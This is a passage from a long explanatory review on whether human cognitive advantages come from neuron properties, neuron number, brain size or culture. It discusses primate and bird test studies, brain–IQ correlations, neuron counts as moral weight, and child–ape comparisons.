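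These strong connections can also change. Viktor Szegedi and colleagues recorded from three cells at a time and found that two pyramidal cells could affect the same interneuron very differently. After a pyramidal cell fired in bursts, its strong connections weakened for tens of minutes, while weak ones hardly changed. Lourenço and Bacci suggest that this gives human circuits another way to adjust, but caution that such experiments use few samples from patients of widely varying ages.

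Other features of human interneurons look more like adjustments to a larger brain. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 to 80 percent of fast-spiking interneurons have insulated axons in humans, compared with 25 to 40 percent in mice. Human fast-spiking cells also have fewer dendritic branch points than those of rats, so signals weaken less on the way to the cell body. Both features keep large cells fast, and Szegedi and colleagues argue that they also save energy. They would help a large cortex work but would not necessarily add a new ability.

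### Does the human cortex have special types of neuron?

The upper layers contain more types of excitatory neurons in humans than in mice. Eichler and colleagues describe work by Berg and colleagues, who found five types in layers 2 and 3 of the human middle temporal gyrus, compared with the three typically found in the equivalent mouse layers. The additional types lie deep in layer 3 and send axons to distant parts of the cortex.

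These cell types are probably not unique to humans, since Jorstad and colleagues found the same ones in this area in all five primate species they compared. The greater variety of cell types compared with mice may therefore be a primate trait, although cells of the same type can still differ in size or wiring between species.

Cells that send axons out of the cerebral hemispheres make up 2 to 6 percent of excitatory neurons in human layer 5 and 20 to 30 percent in mice, according to *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, a 2023 review. The difference could result from scale. If the cortex grew much more than the brainstem and spinal cord, a smaller share of its cells would be enough to control them.

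Von Economo neurons are spindle-shaped cells with one thick dendrite at each end. They occur mainly in the front part of the insula and in the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Great apes, elephants, whales and macaques also have them, though anatomists once thought they were unique to humans. Humans may have more of them or use them differently, but their presence alone can't explain language or abstract reasoning.

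The basic types of cell are among the most consistent traits across species. Mahon finds that pyramidal cell types, their electrical properties and their arrangement into circuits are remarkably similar across marsupials and placental mammals. Most of the human differences are changes to cell types that other mammals also have.

### Synapses that take years to mature

Synapse formation takes about 5 to 10 years in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*. Young connections are easy to change, so slow maturation gives experience more time to shape the cortex. Many researchers think this contributes to human learning. Slow maturation would also fit cultural explanations of human cognitive ability, because children have a great deal to learn from other people.

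How fast neurons mature depends largely on the neurons themselves. When researchers grew neurons from human, chimpanzee and mouse stem cells and transplanted them into mouse cortex, each species' neurons still matured at their own pace.

Two genes found only in humans, *SRGAP2B* and *SRGAP2C*, help to set the pace at which human synapses mature. They are copies of an older gene, *SRGAP2A*, and arose around the time the genus *Homo* appeared. Researchers first tested them by making mouse cortical neurons produce the human proteins. The synapses matured more slowly, the neurons formed more connections, and the mice learned better.

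A later experiment did the reverse, reducing the activity of both genes in human neurons transplanted into mouse cortex. Eighteen months after transplantation, the neurons' synapses were as dense as those in children aged 5 to 10. So the genes are necessary for the slow development of synapses in human neurons, at least in this setting.

The experiments also suggest a mechanism. A protein called SYNGAP1 slows the maturation of synapses, and the protein made by *SRGAP2A* competes with it. The human-specific proteins interfere with the *SRGAP2A* protein, so more SYNGAP1 accumulates at the synapse. In people, losing one working copy of the *SYNGAP1* gene is a significant cause of intellectual disability. Neurons with this defect form mature synapses too early, which suggests that timing matters for cognition, though the defect may also do harm in other ways.

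Another gene, *LRRC37B*, affects how easily neurons fire. Its protein sits at the start of the axon in some human cortical pyramidal cells. When researchers made mouse neurons produce the protein, the neurons became less excitable, because it strengthens the effect of a molecule that inhibits sodium channels. The review suggests that lower excitability may help human neurons handle many more inputs without losing accuracy.

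Chimpanzees have the gene *LRRC37B*, but their cortical pyramidal cells make less of its RNA than human ones do, and researchers could not detect the protein at the start of their axons. This is good evidence of a change in the human lineage, but nobody has shown how it affects behaviour.

### Which differences come from size alone?

A mammal with a thicker cortex should have longer dendrites, because dendrites that reach the surface must extend farther. Some of the seemingly special features of human neurons may therefore be an ordinary result of having a large brain.

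Elephants show that large neurons alone don't produce human cognitive ability. Their cortex has over six times as much tissue per neuron as the human cortex, counting axons and surrounding cells. Humans could still benefit from having neurons that are both large and unusually numerous, or from the shape of their dendrites.

Size alone does not explain the results of the ten-species study or Kanari's hybrid model. Human layer 5 neurons have fewer ion channels than their size predicts, and enlarging mouse dendrites in the model does not produce human-like networks. But a comparison with mice doesn't show whether human neurons differ from those of chimpanzees. Macaques are a closer comparison, and DeFelipe reports that human prefrontal neurons have more spines than macaque ones. This is a difference among primates, but a macaque's brain is also about 16 times lighter than a human's, so size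 may still contribute to it.

Differences between patients add to the uncertainty. Kanari and colleagues found no bias in neuron shape from patients' sex, age or condition, but neurons from the same patient were more alike than neurons from different patients. Results from dozens of cells taken from two or three people may therefore reflect those people more than humans in general.

Researchers can study living human cortex only because some patients need surgery, and they have no similar regular supply from chimpanzees. Neurons grown from chimpanzee stem cells and transplanted into mice could partly substitute for it. Researchers could record from their dendrites, or add *SRGAP2C* to see whether their synapses mature more slowly. However, the cells would develop in the thin cortex of a mouse, where their dendrites might never grow as long as they would in a chimpanzee.

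## Do more cortical neurons make a species better at thinking?

Primates and birds with larger brains or more neurons tend to do better on tests of learning and problem-solving, as the neuron-number explanation predicts. But most of the evidence is about brain size, because researchers have counted neurons in only some of the species they have tested. Results also depend on the task, and very few comparable tests have included elephants and whales, whose huge brains make them the hardest cases. Among people, brain volume explains only about 6 percent of the variation in intelligence scores.

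### Ranking primates across many tests

A single test is a poor basis for ranking species, because an animal may fail through boredom, fear or clumsy hands. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) reduced this problem in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* by combining many tests. They searched for published experiments that compared different genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species) and rewarded the animals for success.

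The search produced 30 procedures of nine types. In detour problems, an animal had to move a piece of food along a bent wire or around an obstacle. In patterned-string problems, it saw several crossing strings and could pull only one, so it had to work out beforehand which string held the food. Other types tested tool use, memory over a delay and the ability to reverse a learned rule.

Deaner and colleagues pooled studies only if their procedures were nearly identical, and left out infants and animals raised in isolation. They ranked the genera within each procedure. For example, seven chimpanzees did better than 16 macaques on 40 kinds of bent-wire problem, so chimpanzees ranked first. Finally, they fitted a statistical model in which a genus could have a general ability, a special talent for one type of problem, or both.

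Primate genera differed significantly in general performance, with great apes doing best, but no genus was especially good at one particular kind of task. Discover's *What Are the Smartest Primates* reports that lemurs clustered at the bottom of the 24 genera. Some genera were tested in only one procedure, so their ranks are uncertain. The ranks also don't show how much performance differed between genera.

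In 2007 Deaner, van Schaik and two colleagues compared these general scores with eight measures of brain size. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the overall size of the brain and of the neocortex predicted the scores well, while measures that corrected for body size did not. This fits the fact that capuchins have a higher encephalization quotient than chimpanzees but usually do worse on tests.

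Whole-brain size predicted the scores as well as neocortex size did, which surprised the team. But the two sizes are so closely correlated across primates that the data could hardly separate their effects. Larger primate brains also nearly always have more cortical neurons, so either brain size or neuron number could explain the scores.

Deaner cautioned against ignoring body size altogether, since a larger body probably needs some extra brain tissue to run it. Men have larger brains than women on average, for example, but there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* similarly argues that if two species have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity to spare.

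*A farewell to EQ* estimates how much brain a larger body needs from primate species in which males are much larger than females, assuming that the sexes are equally capable. The resulting scaling exponent is about 0.27. Doubling body mass would then require 21 percent more brain (2^0.27 = 1.21), compared with 59 percent under Jerison's exponent of two-thirds. A measure based on the lower exponent matched test results better than the encephalization quotient did. Some correction for body size therefore seems necessary, but a much smaller one than the quotient assumes.

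### Two tasks for 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues took a different approach in 2014 and gave the same two tasks to many species. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates but also rodents, dog-like carnivores, birds and the Asian elephant. *The comparative science of “self-control* describes the tasks:

- In the **A-not-B task**, an animal learned that food was always in one place. It then watched the experimenter move the food to another place, and passed if it searched there instead of returning to the old one.
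- In the **cylinder task**, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then used a transparent tube, and the animal passed if it still went around to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food.

Absolute brain volume predicted performance best and explained considerably more of the variation than brain volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

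The sample's breadth is valuable, but the scores are imprecise. Species averaged at most 16 animals (567 ÷ 36), and each animal had only one critical trial in the A-not-B task. If a species' true success rate were 50 percent, a sample of 16 could easily score anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

In the A-not-B task, an animal guessing among three cups would be right a third of the time. *Self-control has a social role in primates* re-examined MacLean's data and found that monkeys and apes were the only group that scored above this level and the only one in which brain size correlated with the score. The other groups were small, with only three species of birds and six of lemurs and their relatives, so a modest effect could have been missed.

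Even monkeys can do poorly on tests of inhibitory control. In *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, 86 free-ranging Japanese macaques averaged 37 percent on the A-not-B task, no better than chance. Another group of 119 averaged 54 percent on the cylinder task, with large differences between individuals.

### Do the tasks measure thinking?

Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's tasks measured something narrower, so they reveal little about how self-control evolved. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* classes the cylinder task as a test of motor self-regulation, the ability to hold back a movement that won't work. This is much less demanding than weighing a present reward against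 a future one.

Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, but in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, four parrot species did much worse on the cylinder task than crows and their relatives, though they improved markedly with practice. Either parrots are bad at stopping a movement or the task is a bad measure of that ability. By contrast, great tits, whose brains weigh about a gram, succeeded about 80 percent of the time in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, close to the level of apes.

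The crows in the earlier study matched great apes despite having far smaller brains. Neuron number may explain this, since *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass. But the parrots scored low despite also having many neurons, so neuron number alone doesn't explain the scores.

The Asian elephant had the largest brain in MacLean's sample and failed badly. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* (Nautilus), Herculano-Houzel suggests that it may not have cared about the food, or may have enjoyed annoying its keepers. An African elephant has 5.6 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as a baboon. If an Asian elephant has a similar number, her theory predicts that it should have done at least as well as most monkeys. The test may also suit elephants poorly, because it requires them to watch a hand and they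 find food largely by smell.

The sample contained no whales or dolphins. If whales have the 3 to 5 billion cortical neurons that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict, the theory implies that they would perform roughly like baboons or elephants. If the higher counts are right, it implies that some would outperform humans. Few laboratories can house such animals, and researchers would have to redesign most tasks for a species without hands.

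### Why related species are not independent data points

Chimpanzees and gorillas inherited their large brains and high test scores partly from a common ancestor, so counting them as two separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how often the two traits have evolved together. The invented numbers below show how misleading this can be.

| Species | Cortical neurons (billions) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
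| Monkey A | 1 | 50 |
| Monkey B | 2 | 40 |
| Ape C | 9 | 90 |
| Ape D | 10 | 80 |

Across the four species, neuron count and score have a correlation of 0.93, but within each pair of close relatives, the species with more neurons has the lower score. The correlation comes entirely from one ancient split, between monkeys and apes, whose scores could also differ because of their hands, eyesight or lifespan.

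A phylogenetic correction uses the species' family tree to allow for this. The simplest form replaces the four species with three independent comparisons: A with B, C with D, and the average monkey with the average ape. Only the last comparison supports the idea that more neurons raise scores.

Most modern studies use an equivalent regression:

score = a + b × neurons + error

An ordinary regression assumes that species' errors are unrelated, whereas the phylogenetic version assumes that species whose lineages separated recently have similar errors. It estimates b, the effect of neurons, on that basis. MacLean and colleagues used a correction of this kind.

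The correction for shared ancestry keeps a large family of similar species from counting as many separate cases, but it doesn't remove other causes that changed at the same time as the brain. If apes evolved more neurons and more skilful hands together, the correction can't separate their effects on the apes' scores.

### Counting neurons in birds

Brain size and neuron number are easier to separate in birds, because some groups pack their neurons much more densely than others. In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) compared neuron counts from 111 bird species with how often people had seen each species do something new in the wild. The counts were obtained with the isotropic fractionator.

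The behavioural data came from more than 4,400 reports of birds eating an unfamiliar food or finding food in a new way, published in 204 ornithology journals between 1960 and 2020. People see more new behaviour in birds they watch more often, so the team corrected for the number of papers on each species. They also corrected for the size of its range, whether it lives in cities or on islands, whether it migrates, and how closely the species are related. The main analysis covered 99 species after they left out owls, which are hard to watch at night.

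Bird species with more neurons in the brain had more reported innovations, especially new techniques, which probably require more thought than trying a new food. The link held when the model included body mass. The number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals, predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which controls more basic functions, so the result is less likely to simply reflect a larger nervous system.

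By contrast, species with more tightly packed neurons had fewer innovations. Larger bird brains tend to have more neurons but lower density, so Sol Rueda and colleagues concluded that neuron number matters more than density. Species with many neurons in the pallium also tended to have large brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size.

This helps explain why earlier studies of birds and primates disagreed. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, innovation in birds correlates with brain size relative to body size, not absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have fairly large brains but seldom innovate. The greater adjutant, a stork weighing over 7 kilograms, has the largest brain of almost 2,000 bird species that Sol Rueda and colleagues measured or compiled, but it ranks only about 300th after correction for body size. Fewer primate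 species have large bodies and poor test scores, so absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better among primates.

Innovation counts measure thinking only indirectly, because a bold bird with a varied diet may try more foods without reasoning better. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) found that birds from the group with the smallest relative brain size could work out how to get food from an unfamiliar device, so a low count doesn't mean that a species can't innovate. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions (r = −0.05), but this is weaker evidence than Sol Rueda and colleagues' result because it lacked their controls.

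Neuron density may help with fine discrimination, even if the total number of neurons matters more for inventing new behaviour. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (2022) combined experiments in which birds and mammals chose the larger of two quantities. After correcting for relatedness, it found that species with more densely packed cortical neurons could tell apart quantities that were closer together.

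### The case for neuron number

Herculano-Houzel argues that neurons are the brain's basic units of information processing, so a brain with more of them can process more. Counting cortical neurons also avoids some problems with other measures. *The elephant brain in numbers* notes that the African elephant has an encephalization quotient of 1.3, about the same as a walrus, camel or squirrel, although elephants behave much more flexibly than that suggests. Cortical neuron counts place elephants well above squirrels but below humans, whereas brain mass places elephants above humans.

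In the elephant paper, Herculano-Houzel's group describe their earlier proposal that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants would surpass humans by that measure, so the group concluded that the number in the cortex matters instead. The revision is reasonable, but it was made to fit the elephant data, so the elephant isn't independent evidence for it.

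Herculano-Houzel has also found that scores on the cylinder task tend to rise with the number of cortical or pallial neurons across primates and birds. Sol Rueda and colleagues point out that her analysis didn't correct for relatedness among species. They made that correction in their own study, but they studied innovation rather than performance on a controlled test.

### The case against relying on it

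Barron and Mourmourakis (2024), in *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, argue that the correlation between neuron number and ability is very noisy and weakens as researchers include a wider range of animals. If neuron number were the main cause of ability, it should predict ability across distant groups as well as within one.

One proposal is to look at the structure of networks instead of the number of neurons. Adding a pathway, adding a layer of processing and changing the pattern of connections all use more neurons or synapses, but each can have a different effect on what the network can do. For example, an artificial network needs an extra layer to compute the exclusive-or operation, however many input units it has.

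Those who think neuron number matters can reply that tests are also harder to compare across distantly related groups, so noisy scores could weaken the correlation even if they are right. Caspar and colleagues share many of Barron and Mourmourakis's doubts, but they criticise how the pair obtained neuron numbers for many of their species. Barron and Mourmourakis's point about networks doesn't depend on these data.

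Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron number correlates with some abilities, but they consider the correlation too weak to infer an animal's behaviour from it. They find it implausible that extra neurons simply "unlock" new abilities. They note that some small-brained fish rival much larger-brained animals on particular tests.

Jensen and colleagues call the number of forebrain neurons the best available brain-based proxy for cognition in birds and mammals. Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 papers cited for this claim used neuron counts directly. They know of only one study, by Sol Rueda and colleagues, that combines measured counts with a correction for relatedness between species. Neuron number could be the best proxy, but on this evidence, few studies have properly compared it with the alternatives.

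Even for primates, the best-studied group, a review by Claudia Fichtel and Susanne Sehner found the evidence that neuron number plays a special role ambiguous. In 2020 Fichtel and colleagues gave three lemur species a set of tests that other researchers had used on monkeys and apes. The lemurs did worse than the monkeys and apes on problems about objects, space and quantity, but equally well on social problems. They included the gray mouse lemur, whose brain weighs about 2 grams.

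This finding suggests that a larger brain may improve some abilities more than others. Deaner and colleagues' general score can't show this, because all their tests were non-social. The finding doesn't make lemurs the equals of apes, and Caspar and colleagues expressly reject that reading.

Statistical choices add to the uncertainty. *Whatever you want*, a 2019 analysis, finds that body size explains more than 90 percent of the variation in primate brain size, leaving little for other factors to explain. Conclusions about diet or social life change with the variables researchers include in the model. A similar problem arises with neuron number, because it rises with body mass, lifespan and the length of childhood.

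The evidence supports a modest version of the theory, that more neurons in the cortex or pallium generally help, particularly among related species. But the number is too rough a guide to rank any given pair of species. Neuron number could still explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because they are close relatives with similar brains, though no cross-species test can show how much it explains.

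### Brain volume and intelligence in people

If more neurons improve thinking, people with more of them might score higher on intelligence tests. Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, so researchers measure brain volume with scans instead. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ.

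Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains, which here is 0.24² = 0.058, or about 6 percent. Pietschnig and colleagues also repeated the analysis with many choices of which studies to include and how to combine them. Most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37, or 1 and 14 percent of the variation. They found signs that selective publication had inflated the estimates somewhat.

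Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided selective publication by announcing their analysis in advance. In about 13,600 British adults, they found a weak but real correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test.

Family background could produce such a link even if brain size had no effect, for example if good childhood nutrition improved both growth and schooling. James Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this by comparing siblings, who share much of their upbringing. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.18 after adjusting for measurement error. This makes a small causal effect more likely.

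### Bigger dendrites, higher scores?

Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) compared patients' IQ scores from before brain surgery with individual upper-layer pyramidal cells in tissue removed from the temporal lobe. Patients with higher scores had cells with longer, more complex dendrites, and those cells' electrical spikes stayed fast during repeated firing.

Dendrite length explained about a quarter of the variation in IQ (a correlation of about 0.5), far more than brain volume does. But this result came from only about 25 patients, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The patients also had brain disease, which could have affected both their cells and their scores.

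A larger study seems to have found the opposite. Erhan Genç and colleagues (2018) used a type of brain scan that estimates how densely dendrites fill the cortex and how much they branch. Among 259 healthy people, those with higher intelligence test scores had a larger cortex but less dense, less branched dendrites. The two studies may not have measured the same thing, since one measured individual cells and Genç's team estimated averages across patches of cortex.

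If Goriounova and colleagues are right, some of the differences in cognitive ability between people may come from the size and speed of their neurons rather than the number.

### Mice, fish and selective breeding

Within a species, individuals with larger brains don't always have more neurons, which makes the human results harder to interpret. Across rodent species, larger brains have more neurons, packed less densely. But among 19 laboratory mice, brain size did not correlate significantly with neuron number, and mice with more neurons had them packed more densely. A study of 66 chickens and junglefowl gave similar results.

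In *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in one species. They raised tilapia, which grow more slowly when crowded, in tanks of 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish. Across the tanks, larger fish had larger brains with more neurons. Among fish from the same tank, those with more neurons had denser brains, not larger ones.

If humans resemble mice in this respect, brain volume is a poor proxy for neuron number, and the 6 percent figure is weak evidence about how much neurons matter. There is a hint of this in the five women's brains in which Lent's group counted neurons, since the second-lightest had the most.

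Studies of neuron number haven't produced a clear result either. Caspar and colleagues cite a study in which neuron number had no effect on the performance of laboratory mice. They report that in people, indirect estimates of neuron number suggest a moderate effect that differs markedly between the sexes.

Selective breeding gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and reported in 2013 that large-brained females were better at learning to use number as a cue for food. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Lucie Marhounová and colleagues later counted neurons in females from these lines, whose relative brain mass differed by more than 15 percent. The large-brained females had more neurons at about the same density.

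The researchers bred fish for brain size, so their study comes close to an experiment on neuron number. But the breeding could also have changed connections, hormones or behaviour, and learning a number cue is very different from human reasoning. The experiment shows that selecting for larger brains can add neurons and improve some kinds of learning at the same time.

### Two different questions

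The reasons one member of a species does better than another can differ from what changed when lineages evolved different abilities. This is because all healthy people share the same basic plan of cortical areas, the same cell types and a long childhood, while species can differ in all of these.

The relationship between brain size and IQ among humans gives the wrong answer when it is used to compare species. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 points higher (0.24 × 15). If the standard deviation of human brain mass is 120 grams, a chimpanzee's brain, which is about 950 grams lighter than a human's, is roughly 8 standard deviations below the human average. The human trend would then predict an IQ of about 71 for a chimpanzee. That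 is obviously wrong, since a person with that score can hold a conversation and a chimpanzee can't.

Neuron number could explain much of the human advantage over other species even if it correlates only weakly with cognitive ability among people. People may all have enough neurons for language and abstract reasoning, so that the remaining variation makes little difference. A strong correlation across species also wouldn't show that a person with more neurons is cleverer.

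### Neuron counts and moral weight

Some people use neuron counts to decide an animal's moral weight, meaning how much its interests should matter compared with a human's. The idea has had supporters in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It gives definite numbers, which help people choose between, for example, a charity for chickens and one for people. A chicken's brain has about 220 million neurons and a human's has 86 billion, so by this method the interests of about 390 chickens would count as much as those of one person.

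If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, an elephant has three times the moral weight of a human if we count all brain neurons, but a third of it if we count only cortical neurons. The theory about cognition can't settle which neurons to count unless moral weight depends on cognition.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies animal welfare among other subjects, argued against the method in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), written by the philosopher Adam Shriver. It considers three reasons for using neuron counts:

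1. More neurons might mean more intelligence, and more intelligence might mean more moral weight. Shriver doubts both steps. The first is uncertain for the reasons that Barron, Mourmourakis and Caspar give, and the second would imply that a clever person's pain matters more than another person's.
2. More neurons might produce more intense pleasure and pain. Shriver finds that many versions of this idea conflict with what researchers know about how brains work. Studies of people don't consistently find that those with larger brain areas for pain feel it more strongly.
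3. An animal might need a minimum number of neurons for abilities that matter morally. But a threshold would only separate animals that have an ability from those that don't. It wouldn't make an animal with twice as many neurons matter twice as much.

Shriver recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about whether a species has particular abilities relevant to its welfare. Someone who thinks each neuron adds a little to experience could still defend using neuron counts alone, but would need evidence for that link, which studies of problem-solving don't provide.

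Relative brain size has a similar problem. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* criticises a review by Lori Marino and colleagues. The review used the high encephalization quotients of dolphins and their relatives as evidence of killer whales' cognitive capacity, and brain anatomy more generally as a guide to the environment they need. Researchers can investigate whether a tank harms a killer whale by studying the animal's health and behaviour directly.

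In 2023 Rethink Priorities used a range of behavioural and biological evidence to compare animals' capacity for good and bad experiences. Its central estimate was that the difference between the best and worst experiences a chicken can have is about a third as large as for a human. This is more than 100 times the weight a chicken would get based on its number of neurons relative to a human's. The estimate depends on contestable judgments about which traits matter, but they at least concern experience rather than problem-solving.

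## How much of the human advantage comes from culture and language?

Culture explains nearly all of the difference between people who can write and do algebra and people who lived before either was invented, because the two groups' brains are about the same size. It explains less of the difference between humans and other apes. Apes raised among people do better on tests than other apes but still fall far short of human adults. How much a species gains from culture therefore seems to depend on its brain.

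### Modern brains came long before writing

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) studied digital casts of the inside of fossil skulls and found that early *Homo sapiens* brains were already within today's size range 300,000 years ago. Brain shape kept changing and became fully modern only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. People began to write about 5,000 years ago, so our species has had writing for less than 2 percent of its history. Pictures are older than writing, and *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* dates the paintings and hand stencils in Cosquer Cave, in southern France, to between 27,000 and 14,000 BC.

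This history shows that a large brain isn't enough for writing or mathematics. Children from societies without writing can learn to read at school, so people 30,000 years ago probably lacked the teaching rather than the ability. But the history doesn't show that a smaller brain would have been enough.

Some researchers credit culture with most of the human advantage. In a paper that Segev summarises, Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska argue that the main step was incorporating tools, language and technology into human thinking, not brain growth alone. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues propose a more specific version, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and understanding their intentions, and that children use these skills to acquire other human knowledge. On this view, a child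 who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this hypothesis against the idea that larger brains make humans better at everything. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

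Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or reaching one with a stick. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
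| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Physical average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **Social average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Chimpanzees and children had equal average scores on the physical tasks, but their scores on individual tasks differed. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. Children were better at using a noise to find a hidden reward (85 percent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill could be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

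The social average also depends heavily on the social learning task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the average and produces about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would average about 69 percent and the chimpanzees 49. In their reply to critics, Herrmann and colleagues explain that children more often followed the demonstrated method exactly, while apes often preferred to solve the problem in their own way. The chimpanzees' score of 10 percent on this task therefore doesn't mean that they rarely learn from others.

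### Did the tests favour the children?

de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, written with Andrew Whiten, objected that the children had a human tester, a parent beside them and spoken instructions. The apes were alone behind a barrier with a member of another species. This should matter most on social tasks, which depend on how the subject relates to the tester.

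Herrmann and colleagues replied that a parent's presence and spoken instructions would help with both kinds of task, so they can't explain a gap that appeared mainly in the social ones. Where possible, they had chosen social tasks on which earlier research found that apes performed about as well with human partners as with ape partners. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and shyness didn't predict social scores.

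A harder objection, made by Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, is that human children see people point and exchange objects every day, while most captive apes don't. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, tested apes raised in a setting rich in human communication. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially in communication, and their scores were very similar to those published for children of two and a half.

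This result weakens the claim that the social gap at that age is entirely inborn. It also supports the cultural view in one respect, because a richer social environment improved the apes' performance. It doesn't show that the apes would have kept up with the children as they grew older.

Another problem was that the children were younger than any of the apes. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with a similar number of chimpanzees and bonobos of about the same ages. Even with ages matched, the children did better on social tasks at age two, and their lead grew. The groups did equally well on physical tasks at two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had not improved.

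Many of the apes were orphans, but Wobber and colleagues found that this didn't affect their scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared about two dozen young apes and found that those raised by their mothers did better on physical tasks but not on social ones. Losing a mother is therefore unlikely to explain the social gap.

### Could a larger brain explain the same scores?

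Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more "cerebral computing power", the children would have outperformed the chimpanzees by a similar amount on every kind of task. Nearly all cortical neurons form before birth, so the children probably had more than twice as many as the chimpanzees. Yet they scored no higher on average on the physical tasks.

But the extra neurons might become useful only as their connections mature, which takes years in humans. The children's lead on physical tasks at age four fits this explanation, but it also fits the cultural one, because four-year-olds have had more time to learn about objects from other people.

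The tests may also be poor at detecting differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques scored about as well as great apes on the same tasks, despite having much smaller brains. If the tasks barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that neuron number doesn't matter.

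### Building on what others have learned

Chimpanzee traditions, such as ways of cracking nuts, vary from place to place. Human culture does too, but it is also cumulative. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, studied this with a three-stage puzzle box. An animal or child had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial to slide it further still, with a better reward at each stage.

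| Group | Time with the box | Reached at least stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 19 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 5 | 1 |
| One group of about 20 capuchins | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In an experiment by Dean and colleagues, children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The researchers saw no such teaching or giving among the chimpanzees or capuchins. The 11 children who received no help all failed to reach the last stage of the task. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible.

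However, they had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the last stage, compared with 15 in groups, but the difference could be due to chance. Being in a group mainly helped children get started, since 27 solved at least the first stage in groups and only 16 did alone.

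The box was therefore not a good model of technology that no individual could invent alone, such as a bow and arrow. Children working alone, without any teaching, also did far better than the chimpanzees. This suggests that the children had an advantage as individuals, although their experience with buttons and dials at home may have helped.

In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner questions whether the children would have shared so readily if the reward had been candy. She thinks cumulative culture is extremely rare in other species but not necessarily absent.

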